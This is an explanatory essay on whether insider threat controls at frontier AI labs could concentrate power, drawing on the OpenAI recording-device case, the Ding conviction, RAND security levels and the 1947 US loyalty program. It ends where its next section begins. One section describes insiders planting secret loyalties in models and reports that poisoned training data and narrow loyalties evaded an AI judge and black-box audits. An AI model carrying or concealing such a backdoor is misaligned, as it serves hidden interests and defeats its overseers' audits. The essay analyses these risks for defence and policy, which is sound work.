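# Could insider threat controls at frontier AI labs become tools of power concentration?

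## What insider threat controls are and how they can give power to those who run them

Insider threat controls are the measures an organization takes against harm by people inside it. The organization checks applicants before hiring them, limits what each employee can access, records what employees do on its computers, and investigates and dismisses those who break the rules. Governments have used such controls on their own officials for decades. Frontier AI labs (the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind) are now building up their own, largely because foreign governments want what the labs have. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* that Anthropic has hired people with a background in US intelligence to look for risks among its employees.

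Whoever runs these controls gains power over the people subject to them. Someone who can read employees' messages, search their files and fire them can use those powers against a thief, but also against an employee who objects to something the leadership is doing. This raises the question of whether controls that protect a lab from its staff could also help a few people at the top gather power that nobody else can check.

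The question is hard because a rogue employee and an employee who resists a rogue leader can look alike. Suppose an engineer discovers that an executive has ordered a hidden change to a model. The engineer copies the training records late one evening and writes to an outside lawyer on an encrypted app. If the engineer were instead copying the records to sell them to a foreign intelligence service, the monitoring team would see much the same pattern of an unusual download at an unusual hour, followed by contact with an outsider. Rex Booth, SailPoint's chief information security officer, describes a milder version of the problem in SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar*. He argues that when somebody is using valid credentials, it is "incredibly difficult to decipher" whether the cause is malice, a mistake or a stolen account. Telling malice from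 conscience is harder still, because the conscientious engineer also meant to take the files. OpenAI set off an argument of this kind in October 2026 when it dismissed three safety researchers over what *OpenAI Fires Safety Researchers as Confidentiality and AI Oversight Collide* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes as alleged mishandling of confidential information.

### Who counts as an insider

The usual American definition of an insider comes from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which advises companies and public bodies. CISA's *Defining Insider Threats* defines an insider as anyone who has or had authorized access to an organization's resources, or knowledge of them. This includes employees, contractors, vendors, repair workers and people who know the business strategy.

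Insider threats also include executives, though people tend to picture a junior employee with a grudge. Banerjee and Aarne (2026) argue in *AI Integrity* that executives at AI companies need particular scrutiny. Senior leaders can often override security controls, explain away unusual access as a business need, and may be able to influence reviews of their own conduct.

CISA defines an insider *threat* just as broadly. The definition covers carelessness and accidents as well as malice, and it lists "unauthorized disclosure of information" alongside espionage, sabotage and terrorism. It has no exception for disclosures that expose wrongdoing.

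*I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) defines an insider more narrowly, as a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways. This definition helps classify accidents, but not the cases of the engineer and the lawyer. An employee who reports a rogue chief executive betrays the executive's trust but arguably stays loyal to the organization. Whether that employee is a threat depends on who decides what the organization's interests are, which is ordinarily the leadership.

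### The controls, in order of use

Martin and Mercer divide the measures into those that come before the organization trusts a person with access and those that come after. Governance and workplace culture underlie both.

Insider threat controls start with vetting, in which checkers confirm an applicant's identity, look for a criminal record, and verify their education and work history. They may also look for large debts, psychological vulnerabilities or ties to hostile groups. Some employers add psychological assessments, because narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism are associated with a slightly higher risk. In *年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu about the labs' hunt for insider-risk specialists, Verkada's security chief recommends that firms whose work touches national security go further, with checks on applicants' finances, social lives and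 social media, a polygraph where necessary, and regular financial checks after hiring. Security and hiring staff see the findings, but the applicant may see only the decision.

Vetting is limited because most known insiders turned after they joined. Martin and Mercer say that infiltrators who arrive with hostile plans already formed are less common. Much of the protection therefore has to come from the measures that follow, which are also more intrusive.

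Once a person is inside, the organization limits their access. Compartmentalization gives each person access only to what their work requires. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that OpenAI has used it to wall off code, data and even conversations between teams. Access systems record who opened which door or file, and security staff can read those records. Compartmentalization also determines how much any one employee knows about what the rest of the company is doing.

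Then there is user activity monitoring, the recording and analysis of what people do on an organization's computers and networks. Guidance from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, or ODNI, describes what US agencies should be able to collect:

- every keystroke
- the full content of applications such as email and chat
- captures of the screen
- the movements of a file, even after somebody renames it or moves it

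The agency must also be able to tie all of this to a particular user. Private labs do not have to meet that standard, but their tools have related functions. Huxiu reports that investigators at OpenAI and Anthropic use different types of software to pool security logs from across the company, watch for sensitive data leaving it, and flag sudden changes in a person's behavior. Martin and Mercer also count confidential channels for reporting a co-worker who is acting strangely among the standard measures.

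Under the minimum standards in ODNI (2021), agencies must restrict access to monitoring methods and results. They must also warn users that the network is monitored and get signed agreements from staff who are cleared to see classified information. Staff therefore know that they are monitored, but not what the monitoring has found.

An alert can lead to an investigation, which can end in dismissal. The investigator pulls the logs, may examine devices, and interviews the employee and others. Security Today's *CISA Expands Insider Threat Guidance* (2026) reports that CISA's revised guide of September 2026 recommends a group that pools information from physical security, human resources, IT, legal and privacy staff. This is sensible, because a late-night download is hard to interpret without knowing, for example, that the employee resigned that morning. It also lets a few people see an employee's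 whole working life.

Under a federal security control that STIG Viewer reproduces, the head of the agency names a senior official to implement and oversee the insider threat program. That official therefore reviews their own work and owes the position to the agency head.

These measures are hard to judge because no one knows how well they work. Martin and Mercer, who want more personnel security, say that many of its practices have limited evidence behind them and that practitioners still struggle to find reliable signs that someone is becoming a threat. Without reliable signs, the people who run a program have more room to use their own judgment about who is a threat.

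### How a control turns into leverage

Power concentration occurs when one person or a small group gains decisive power and others can no longer hold them to account. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers an extreme case, in which AI gives almost all global power to one country, one company or even one person. Milder forms also matter. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026), a paper on human rights in the European Union, finds concentrated power most troubling when the people it affects cannot understand a decision, negotiate, go elsewhere or get a review. An employee under secret investigation can be in roughly that position.

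The controls give the people who run them leverage, the ability to make others comply because one can expose, exclude or dismiss them. There seem to be five main ways to get this leverage.

1. Choosing who is hired. A vetting team that looks into debts and foreign contacts also learns what applicants have posted and how they left their last job. If its managers would rather not employ anyone who has spoken out against a former employer, they can call that a risk of unauthorized disclosure, and the file will look like ordinary caution. Over some years this could produce a staff with few objectors in it, without a single dismissal.

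2. Removing objectors. A confidentiality rule broad enough to catch every leak will also catch small breaches by honest people, and whoever runs the investigations chooses which breaches to pursue. The charge can be perfectly true and still be selective. To prove that from outside, one would have to know who else broke the rule and kept their job.

3. Deterring reports. Monitoring works partly by announcement. Martin and Mercer describe messages that organizations put out so that would-be insiders feel vulnerable to detection. An employee who is thinking of writing to a regulator reads the same messages, and cannot be sure which emails the software will flag. This may well be the largest effect of the five, and it is the hardest to measure, since a report that nobody made leaves no record.

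4. Collecting damaging personal information. A polygraph session or a review of somebody's finances can turn up an affair, an illness or a gambling debt that has nothing to do with spying. The person holding the file need not publish it or even mention it, so long as the employee knows it exists. CISA does tell insider threat teams to keep strict confidentiality and to share such information only with those who need it, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases New Guidance on Assembling Multi-Disciplinary Insider Threat Management Teams*. That protects employees from gossip. It also means that few people would notice if somebody powerful asked for a file.

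5. Exempting those at the top. A security recruiter in Huxiu's article says that security teams have no veto and that executives do as they like. The former security head of the chip-equipment maker ASML adds that 90% of companies ignore the risk of somebody compromising their executives, which is a practitioner's impression and not a measurement. Compartmentalization can have a similar result with no exemption at all. Banerjee and Aarne recommend it for the teams that filter training data, but they concede in a footnote that it concentrates power among the few researchers who know the whole process.

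The fifth matters most for the others, because a chief executive who is subject to the same logging and investigators as everyone else finds it harder to misuse either.

### What could happen without the controls

The case for the controls is at least as strong, and part of it rests on the same fear of concentrated power.

The simpler danger is theft of a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, because anyone who copies the weights has the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the cost of developing a closed model in the hundreds of millions of dollars, and warns that a stolen one could run without any of its developer's safeguards. Insiders don't have to break in as outsiders do, because they already have valid credentials and know the systems, as the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) points out. That report cites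 a Google employee whom US prosecutors charged with taking AI trade secrets to start a company in China, and an intern who allegedly sabotaged a model's training by tampering with code, though little is public about the intern. The labs' own AI tools increase the damage a malicious insider can do, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026).

An insider could also alter the model instead of stealing it, for example by giving it a secret loyalty, which is a hidden disposition to serve one person or group. An attacker usually needs inside access to plant one during the later stages of training, because the data for those stages is mostly private. Finding it afterwards may be very difficult. Banerjee and Aarne describe an experiment called Phantom Transfer, in which an AI judge was told exactly how the attack worked and what behavior it would produce, but still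 failed to filter out the poisoned examples. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) reports that a narrow secret loyalty evaded tests that examine only a model's outward behavior. Banerjee and Aarne did not think that the models of the time could scheme persistently for someone, but thought that this might change soon.

If nobody can rely on inspecting the finished model, labs have to control who has access to it during training. This is why people who worry about power grabs often want more security. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) calls for security that would hold even against senior executives. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) includes vetting suited to people with access to sensitive AI capabilities among its priorities. Some of its writers disclose that they work for a company that sells security assessments to the labs, but the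 basic point does not depend on them.

A skeptic can point out that, as of December 2025, there was no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. This could mean the danger is smaller than security people think, that existing controls work, or that the best thieves have gone unnoticed. Martin and Mercer lean towards the last explanation, because capable insiders hide their actions and organizations tend to treat a lack of detected incidents as evidence of safety. The public evidence does not show which explanation is right.

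A lab that dropped its insider threat controls would still face the risk that its own leaders misuse their power. An executive who wanted a model loyal to them could get one more easily if nobody logged changes to the training data. The current disagreement is over who should run the controls and who should be able to stop whoever runs them.

### Four questions for every case

Governments and companies have used such controls since long before AI, so past cases can help show whether the people who run them abuse them. The same four questions apply to a government loyalty program of 1947 and to a dismissal at an AI lab in 2026.

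1. Who held the control? This means the person who could actually open a file or order a dismissal, who may not be the one on the organization chart.
2. What did it catch? Real spies, thieves and saboteurs count in a control's favor, and so does harm it plausibly deterred, though deterrence is much harder to establish.
3. Whom was it used against? Some innocent people will come under suspicion in any program, because real spies are rare and no test is perfect. A pattern of critics and rivals among them is a different matter.
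4. Which check worked, and how quickly? A check is a person, body, rule or procedure outside the controller's command that can expose, block or reverse a misuse: a court, say, or a legislature, a newspaper or an independent board. Speed matters because an objector who wins their job back years later has usually lost the chance to stop whatever they were objecting to.

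## The recording device at OpenAI and the controls labs now apply to their staff

On September 30, 2026, OpenAI staff found a thumb-sized recording device behind a television in an executive conference room. Nine days later, the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi engineer who had joined OpenAI in July 2025. Huxiu cites the device as one reason labs are rushing to hire insider-risk specialists. The investigation drew on several of the controls that labs use, and a judge has already examined part of the evidence.

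### How the device came to light

The U.S. Department of Justice's press release *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) summarizes the allegations in the criminal complaint. On or about September 28, somebody wrapped the device in toilet paper and plugged it into a USB port on the back of the television. Alfozan had no authority to attend meetings in the room, which often covered unpublished research, product plans and dealings with governments.

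*FBI says an OpenAI engineer used his wife's AI chatbot* (Gioino, 2026) gives further details from an FBI agent's affidavit. About six weeks before the discovery, Alfozan allegedly asked an AI assistant that OpenAI provides to employees which meeting rooms held six or more people, where high-level meetings took place, and where the company met outside partners. In the last week of September, someone using a chatbot account linked to Alfozan's wife asked for help building an audio recorder. The FBI connects that account to Alfozan through shared identifiers and internet addresses. Prosecutors have not charged his wife.

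According to the allegations in a later court filing, Alfozan also used an internal AI tool to look for documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and tried to find out which OpenAI officials were most likely to meet Saudi ministers (Reuters, in AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say*, 2026).

OpenAI had no camera in the room when the device was installed, but the company and the FBI moved quickly once staff found it. OpenAI asked its own AI models to identify the device, according to *OpenAI says it found a 'sophisticated recording device' hidden in its offices* (Bonifacic, 2026). Cameras elsewhere in the building had recorded Alfozan near the room on ten days in September, including for more than four hours on September 28. By October 5 the room had a camera, which filmed him looking behind the television. That same day, security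 staff searched a bag he had left in a printer room, found a second recording board next to his wallet and ID, and kept the board. Alfozan later sent the company a list of "stolen" items, which, as Gioino quotes it, included cash, sunglasses and headphones but no circuit board.

The controls therefore seem to have worked much better for identifying a suspect than for preventing the recording. Fortune asked OpenAI whether Alfozan's questions to the assistant had alerted the company before staff found the device, but had received no reply when Gioino's article appeared. It would not be very surprising if they hadn't, because a new employee planning a meeting with a supplier might ask nearly the same things, and software sensitive enough to flag such questions would flag many innocent people.

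### The charge and the evidence so far

Prosecutors have charged Alfozan with one count under the federal Wiretap Act, which makes it a crime to intercept, or try to intercept, private speech with a device. The maximum sentence is five years. The charge does not require a foreign government's involvement, and Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026) notes that the complaint does not allege spying.

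Officials have described the case in much broader terms. In the Justice Department's press release, the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, spoke of protecting American intellectual property "from foreign threats", and the US attorney referred to people who seek to steal American technology. On October 18 prosecutors told the court that Alfozan had been in frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family, who had tried several times to recruit him for an AI venture in Saudi Arabia. They said Alfozan might have wanted to help his own business prospects, a foreign government or both, and that more serious charges could follow.

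Prosecutors also argued that Alfozan would flee. He had a one-way ticket to Riyadh for October 12, and prosecutors say the Saudi government had booked the family's flights, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. The Saudi consulate in Los Angeles had offered to pay his bond, whatever the amount. Magistrate Judge Alex Tse compared the offer to a blank check and on October 19 ordered Alfozan held until trial.

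Five weeks later the judge reversed the order. "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," Tse said at a hearing on November 24, adding that the government did not have one. Alfozan's lawyer had argued that prosecutors admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets or working as a Saudi agent. Prosecutors replied that their investigation was not over. The judge set a $1 million bond, required an ankle monitor and barred Alfozan from leaving Northern California. Alfozan is to pay half the bond himself, with three old friends guaranteeing the rest, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026).

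The evidence for the recording charge appears to have grown. In October it was unclear whether the device had captured anything, because OpenAI could not recover or decrypt any file on its memory card. Prosecutors have since said that they found hundreds of audio files on Alfozan's personal computer, dozens of them from meetings or conversations at OpenAI throughout September (Bot Mutiny, *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room*, 2026). They also allege that he uploaded files to Dropbox and photographed confidential ones (Moon, *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*, 2026). OpenAI dates the device to about September 28, so any recordings from earlier in the month must have come from another recorder or an earlier installation.

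No jury has heard the evidence yet, and jury selection is due to begin on January 20, 2027. The public evidence that Alfozan secretly recorded colleagues looks fairly strong, but the evidence that he did it for Saudi Arabia looks weak.

The difference became public because the case went to court. An FBI agent had to swear to the facts, defense lawyers could answer them, and a judge who had accepted the government's account of the risk could change course a few weeks later. If OpenAI had simply fired Alfozan as a suspected spy, nobody outside the company would have been able to tell the two claims apart. The three safety researchers whom OpenAI fired on October 1 had no such hearing first.

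### Linwei Ding and the theft of Google's trade secrets

The other leading case, which a jury has decided, is that of Linwei Ding, a Google engineer. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft* announced in March 2024 that a grand jury had indicted him on four counts of stealing trade secrets. According to the department, Ding moved confidential files from Google's network to a personal account while secretly affiliated with AI companies in China. The files described the chips and software that Google uses in its data centers to train and run large AI models, but did not include model weights.

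Prosecutors later widened the indictment, and in January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. Economic espionage carries up to 15 years in prison per count, and trade secret theft up to 10. To convict on the espionage counts, the jury had to find that Ding intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or an entity it controls. Prosecutors have not charged Alfozan with anything of that kind.

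According to the indictment, Ding began copying files in May 2022 and continued for about a year. Google's investigators noticed a further upload in December 2023, then found the earlier ones in the company's logs. Google had therefore been recording the relevant activity for about 19 months before anyone analyzed it properly. For people who want stronger controls, this is an argument for better analysis of the data companies already collect. It also means that collecting more data about everybody would not necessarily have caught Ding sooner.

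These cases at two companies show that an engineer with ordinary access can do serious harm without holding a senior post. Two cases are too few to establish how common such insiders are.

### Complaints that OpenAI's controls were too weak

Some former OpenAI employees were not surprised to hear about the recording device. Five people familiar with the company's practices told Reuters that staff had raised security concerns since before ChatGPT launched in late 2022. They took these concerns to top executives and the board. Some came away thinking management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic.

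Their main complaint was that each employee could see too much. OpenAI kept most of its code in one large repository, so anyone with access to it could read the technical details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. The company also kept much of its research documentation on GitHub and Slack. The repository's size and complexity may once have deterred some attackers, but AI agents can now search that much material. Will DePue, a researcher who resigned in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" because the competition is so tense.

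OpenAI disputes a good part of this. The company told Reuters that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the main repository does not contain model weights. Spokesperson Elana Widmann said that OpenAI invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and foreign states, and that its recent actions show the program "doing its job".

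The two accounts are partly compatible. OpenAI was already isolating its teams from one another in 2025, and one of Reuters's sources agreed that the company had restricted access to sensitive work. The former employees may be describing an older OpenAI, or the large body of work that the company never classed as most sensitive. They spoke anonymously, and some may have left on bad terms. OpenAI has obvious reasons to defend its record while it prepares to sell shares to the public. But it has also acted as if the critics had a point. One of Reuters's sources said that Thibault Sottiaux, a senior executive who oversees product development, moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to security work in August 2026, before anyone found the recording device.

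Leopold Aschenbrenner, a technical program manager who had earlier criticized OpenAI's weak security, had left the company by then. Huxiu recounts that in early 2023 a hacker got into a forum where OpenAI staff discussed their work and stole details of the company's AI designs. OpenAI told its employees that April but did not tell the public or the police, because the hacker had taken no customer data and executives saw no link to a foreign government. Aschenbrenner then wrote a memo to the board, warning that the company was doing far too little to stop foreign powers from stealing its secrets. OpenAI dismissed him in the spring of 2024 for leaking information, but he considers the dismissal politically motivated.

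Outsiders cannot easily judge who is right about that. But the employee had asked for stronger controls against spies before he lost his job under a rule against disclosure, which shows that objectors do not always want looser security than managers do.

### Rooms, code and recruits

Since then the labs have added several kinds of controls. According to Constantin's summary of a November 2026 Financial Times article on how the companies are responding to espionage, OpenAI has put turnstiles and "tented spaces" around parts of its offices. It has also separated private meeting rooms from public ones, with different access rules for each. Meta's Superintelligence Lab occupies a building in Menlo Park that is closed to other employees, and even senior vice-presidents need advance approval to enter.

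Unusually, Meta's rule restricts people near the top of the company. But if the head of the lab grants the approval, the rule also keeps out senior colleagues who might want to see what the lab is doing.

The people in charge of security increasingly come from government. OpenAI has hired from the CIA, and in August 2025 it appointed Aristedes Mahairas, who had spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, as its global head of corporate security. Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency, has sat on OpenAI's board since 2024. Anthropic's national security advisory council, set up in 2025, includes David Cohen, twice deputy director of the CIA. Anthropic told the Financial Times that it uses strict personnel vetting, access controls and insider-risk monitoring.

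According to job advertisements that Huxiu describes, OpenAI's senior global security investigator should "hunt" for threats and run complex investigations that may last months. The evidence may come from logs, forensic examination of devices, access records, public sources or interviews. The job requires at least eight years of experience and a US security clearance, and pays a base salary of $230,400 to $500,000. In early 2024, OpenAI advertised for an "insider risk investigator" with three years of experience, at $140,000 to $275,000.

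Anthropic splits the work between two jobs. A threat intelligence engineer tracks outside groups that target AI labs. An internal risk investigator handles alerts about Anthropic's own staff, runs investigations from start to finish, and holds "sensitive interviews" with employees and others connected to a case. The investigator is supposed to put "our people" ahead of data and infrastructure, and part of the job is to protect employees by working out whether an outsider is targeting them.

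Anthropic raised the same concern in its filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before listing its shares in November 2026. It wrote that people using false identities had already applied to work there and that it expected more to do so. It also warned that foreign states and competitors could pressure staff after they join. An employee under such pressure might badly need a security team they can trust, and would probably be slower to approach one they associate with dismissals.

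The most widely repeated figures on this hiring come from Revelio Labs, a workforce data company. Huxiu reports that Revelio counted 33 insider-risk openings at Anthropic so far in 2026, 14 in 2025, and nine in an earlier year, which the body of the article implies was 2024 but its summary gives as 2023. For OpenAI, the count rose from nine in 2025 to 22 in 2026. These figures seem to cover openings, not people who have started work, and Huxiu cites a former Secret Service agent as saying that both companies were struggling to fill the jobs. The trend is clearly upward, but it started from a very low base, and a few dozen openings are too few to make up a large security service.

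Stronger controls on staff don't prevent attacks through a lab's outside suppliers. The security firm Cathedral tested Anthropic's suppliers of personnel, customer-management and IT software in a program in which Anthropic invited outsiders to look for weaknesses. Huxiu reports that within 12 hours Cathedral's AI agents had reached meeting notes, details of employees' pay, job offers and Slack messages about Anthropic's most advanced models. Anthropic said that this involved a limited number of systems and no weights or code. If a lab gathers more personal information about its staff for vetting and investigations, attackers could steal more of it this way.

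### RAND's security levels and the insiders they cover

The labs' ideas about how much protection they need owe a lot to a report from 2024. Nevo and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a US research organization, proposed five security levels in *Securing AI Model Weights*. Each level describes the strongest attacker that a lab could probably stop:

1. amateurs
2. professional hackers working opportunistically
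3. criminal syndicates and insiders
4. the standard operations of leading state cyber agencies
5. the top-priority operations of the most capable states

Insiders first appear at the third level, but the higher levels also involve them because a foreign state can recruit or coerce an employee. The report recommended that labs keep copies of the weights on a small number of monitored systems, give fewer people access to the weights, and set up insider threat programs.

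RAND's levels were a proposal that no lab had to adopt. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* used them in February 2025 to recommend how well to protect models with particular dangerous capabilities. Anthropic's safety policy included its own standard, called ASL-3. In May 2025, eight days before first applying ASL-3 to a model, Anthropic narrowed the standard's scope to leave out "sophisticated insiders" as well as insiders working for a state. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, objected that the change exempted theft by any employee with access to systems that process the weights.

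By making the change, Anthropic admitted there were limits to what it could reliably prevent, but this did not mean that it had stopped watching such employees. Those limits also explain some of the hiring since. If a lab cannot make theft technically impossible for the engineers who work most closely with its models, it has to rely more on judging and monitoring them. Judging and monitoring depend heavily on the discretion of whoever does them. Technical limits, such as systems that nobody can copy weights from, leave much less to discretion and also apply to executives.

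### AI as an investigator

The labs have begun to use their own models for this work. The Information reported in February 2026, citing one unnamed person familiar with the system, that OpenAI's security staff were using a special version of ChatGPT to trace leaks. They reportedly gave it the text of a news article about the company, and it searched internal documents and employees' Slack and email messages. It pointed to files or channels containing the published information and to the people who had access to them. It is unclear whether the tool has ever identified a leaker. Anthropic's use of AI is better documented, because the company has advertised for an internal risk investigator who can use Claude and Claude Code to speed up investigations.

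A tool like the one at OpenAI can only narrow the list of suspects. If 200 people could open the document behind a news story, the tool could list and perhaps rank them, but someone would still have to decide whom to interview first and whose messages to read more closely. An investigator who already considers a particular employee a nuisance might start with that person, and the search would still look methodical.

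AI's larger effect may be to reduce the labor that monitoring requires. A company with thousands of employees could always store their messages, but its few investigators could read very little of them. That limit gave staff some protection, though nobody had designed it to. An AI model can read everything, and it lets a smaller team do the work, so fewer people would be in a position to notice an improper request or refuse to carry it out.

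AI could also make misuse easier to detect. If a lab logged every question an investigator asked the model, an independent reviewer could check whether searches about critics had a proper basis. The logs of Alfozan's questions to OpenAI's assistant show how revealing such a record can be. Neither company has disclosed whether anyone outside the security team reviews its investigators' questions.

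### Who the investigators answer to

The labs have disclosed very little about their reporting lines. In Huxiu's account of OpenAI's advertisement, the investigator works with the human resources, legal and IT departments and, where necessary, with the police. Those three departments ultimately answer to the chief executive. Mahairas runs corporate security, while Sottiaux leads the effort to secure internal systems and also has a senior role in product development. Nakasone's seat gives OpenAI's board a member who understands such investigations, but it does not by itself require any case to go to the board. Anthropic's national security council is an advisory body.

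So these teams probably could not investigate a chief executive on their own authority. A junior investigator who noticed strange downloads from the chief executive's account would have to report them to someone whose career depends on the chief executive. Even if the investigator did report them, no published rule at OpenAI or Anthropic appears to protect the resulting investigation or specify who would take it over.

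A law firm, rather than the security staff, ran the only previous inquiry into the head of a frontier lab. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. The company reinstated him five days later, after most of the staff had threatened to leave. The board then hired the law firm WilmerHale, which interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024 OpenAI published a short summary but not the full report. The summary said that the old board had acted within its discretion but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal.

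That inquiry shows that a board can have a chief executive investigated if it wants to and can pay for outside help, but it took a public crisis to bring the inquiry about. Directors who hear only from management may never learn that there is something to investigate, and outside lawyers would normally depend on the company's own staff to find and hand over the logs.

Most of what labs publish about these controls is in job advertisements, general statements and, now that Anthropic has listed its shares, warnings to investors. No frontier lab appears to publish how many employees it investigates each year, how many it dismisses as a result, or how many of those had previously raised concerns.

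## The US federal loyalty program, 1947 to 1959

In 1947 the US government began checking the loyalty of its entire civilian workforce, about two million people. It had some reason to, because Soviet intelligence had recruited many federal employees in the 1930s and during the Second World War. But much of the pressure for the program was political. According to EBSCO, most accounts agree that President Harry Truman's administration did not see Communist subversion as a major problem but felt it had to respond. Republicans had just won control of Congress after making anti-communism a main theme of their campaign. Handler (2026), in *The Administrative Law of McCarthyism*, argues that conservatives in Congress also wanted to regain influence over agencies that Democrats had been staffing since 1933. Senator Alexander Wiley warned about "men of leftist thinking" in government as well as about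 Communists.

No one person controlled the program. The FBI gathered the information, the attorney general decided which organizations were suspect, and the head of each department decided who kept their job. Congressional committees could embarrass any official who seemed too lenient.

### From a name check to a hearing

*Executive Order 9835*, which President Truman signed on March 21, 1947, required every agency to send the FBI the names of all its employees. The FBI checked the names against its files and reported any matches. Applicants for federal jobs faced a wider search that included military intelligence, local police, schools, former employers and the House Committee on Un-American Activities. Any derogatory information about an applicant's loyalty led to a full field investigation, in which agents interviewed people who knew the applicant. For existing employees, the agency head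 decided how much further to investigate.

Investigators also worked from a list of organizations that the attorney general considered totalitarian, fascist, communist or subversive. Membership in a listed organization, or "sympathetic association" with one, counted against an employee. The attorney general gave the organizations no hearing before listing them. Some sued, and the Supreme Court revived their lawsuits in 1951. The Veterans Administration reproduced the list in *Employee Loyalty Program*, a circular to all its staff, so they knew which groups it was safest to avoid.

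An employee charged with disloyalty could have a hearing before a board of at least three people from the same department, and could bring a lawyer and witnesses. The employee's agency had to state the charges, but only as fully as it thought security allowed, and the FBI could withhold its informants' names even from the agency. Employees who lost could appeal to the agency head, and then to a Loyalty Review Board, whose rulings were formally only advice. This board was part of the Civil Service Commission, which managed federal employment.

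Dorothy Bailey, who trained staff at the US Employment Service, went through most of this process after the government rehired her in 1948. A regional loyalty board wrote that it had information that she was or had been a Communist. She denied this under oath, according to the D.C. Circuit's *Bailey v. Richardson* (1950), but admitted having briefly belonged to a group on the attorney general's list. Her pastor and three officials from her agency testified for her, and about 70 people later supplied affidavits.

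Nobody testified against Bailey. According to Edgerton's dissent in *Bailey v. Richardson*, the case against her consisted of FBI reports of unsworn statements by people whom neither she nor the board could identify. Bailey asked whether any of them had been active in her union, which had factional quarrels. Seth Richardson, chairman of the Loyalty Review Board, replied that he had not "the slightest knowledge as to who they were". The board upheld her dismissal in February 1949.

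One member of the regional board had asked Bailey whether she had written to the Red Cross about its segregation of blood by race. Edgerton lists questions from other hearings, including whether an employee entertained Black guests at home and why another owned records by the singer Paul Robeson. Such questions were unlikely to identify a Soviet agent, who could lie, but everyone else in the office learned from them which opinions could put a job at risk.

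### Looser tests for dismissal

In its early years the Loyalty Review Board was milder than the order required. Handler found in the board's archives that Richardson had at first assumed employees had to prove their loyalty beyond a reasonable doubt. A civil service commissioner objected that the drafters had meant to make the government's burden heavier than it had been in wartime. The board then decided that the evidence as a whole had to point to disloyalty. It told agencies that only present disloyalty mattered, and that belonging to a listed group normally could not settle a case by itself. These protections did little for someone like Bailey, who couldn't see the evidence the board was weighing.

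Congress kept complaining that the board was too lenient. Over six years, two presidents made it easier to dismiss people:

- In 1947 the government needed "reasonable grounds" for believing that an employee was disloyal.
- In April 1951 Truman (1951), in *Executive Order 10241*, changed the test to "a reasonable doubt" about the employee's loyalty.
- In April 1953 Eisenhower (1953), in *Executive Order 10450*, required each person's employment to be "clearly consistent with the interests of the national security".

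After the 1951 change, unresolved doubt about loyalty counted against the employee and was enough for dismissal. Eisenhower's order went further by making loyalty only one of many considerations. It required agencies to look for heavy drinking, drug addiction, dishonesty, serious mental illness, "sexual perversion" and anything else that might expose a person to pressure. Some of these checks are reasonable for people who handle secrets, but the order applied to every department.

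Eisenhower also told agency heads to review every employee who had been fully investigated under Truman, and to reconsider cases decided under a weaker standard. An employee cleared by a board in 1948 could therefore lose their job in 1953 on the same facts. The Loyalty Review Board stopped taking new appeals, so agency heads' decisions about their own staff were final unless a court intervened.

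Eisenhower's order also treated leaks more harshly. Truman's order had counted an unauthorized disclosure against an employee only if the circumstances might indicate disloyalty. Eisenhower's dropped that condition, so it covered an employee who disclosed security information to expose wrongdoing as well as one who sold it.

### How many people lost their jobs

The Loyalty Review Board's forecast, which Handler quotes, was that investigators would look closely at about 36,000 existing employees and that about 3,900 would go on to hearings and appeals. The usual figures for Truman's program, up to its end in 1953, are these:

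| Stage | Approximate number |
|---|---|
| Employees and applicants whose names the government checked | 4.7 million |
| Cases that went on to a full investigation | 26,000 |
| People who resigned or withdrew applications while their cases were open | 6,800 |
| People whom agencies dismissed or refused to hire as disloyal | 560 |

Counting the Eisenhower years up to 1956, the historian Landon Storrs estimates that the government screened more than five million people and dismissed about 2,700, while about 12,000 resigned.

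Dismissals were rare, which Handler rightly calls surprising. The resignations are harder to interpret. Some of those who left may have had something to hide, while others had found a better job or could not face a public hearing about their friends. Politicians had reasons to prefer large totals. In January 1954 Eisenhower told Congress that more than 2,200 employees had left under the new security program, but the figure combined several kinds of security risk and did not show how many employees were disloyal.

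These counts also leave out workers outside the civil service. vLex's *Loyalty-Security Programs* describes parallel programs for the armed services, defense contractors and maritime workers. The contractors' program alone covered about three million people.

The program had a poor record of catching spies. Richardson told a Senate subcommittee in 1950 that the FBI's loyalty investigations had not produced evidence of espionage in a single case. *Truman orders loyalty checks of federal employees*, an article on History.com, reports that the checks found only a few employees of doubtful loyalty. This is partly because the FBI handled suspected spies separately from the loyalty boards, often for years and in secret. The checks may also have deterred some recruits or pushed some agents out of government, though nobody has shown how many.

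### How the real spies came to light

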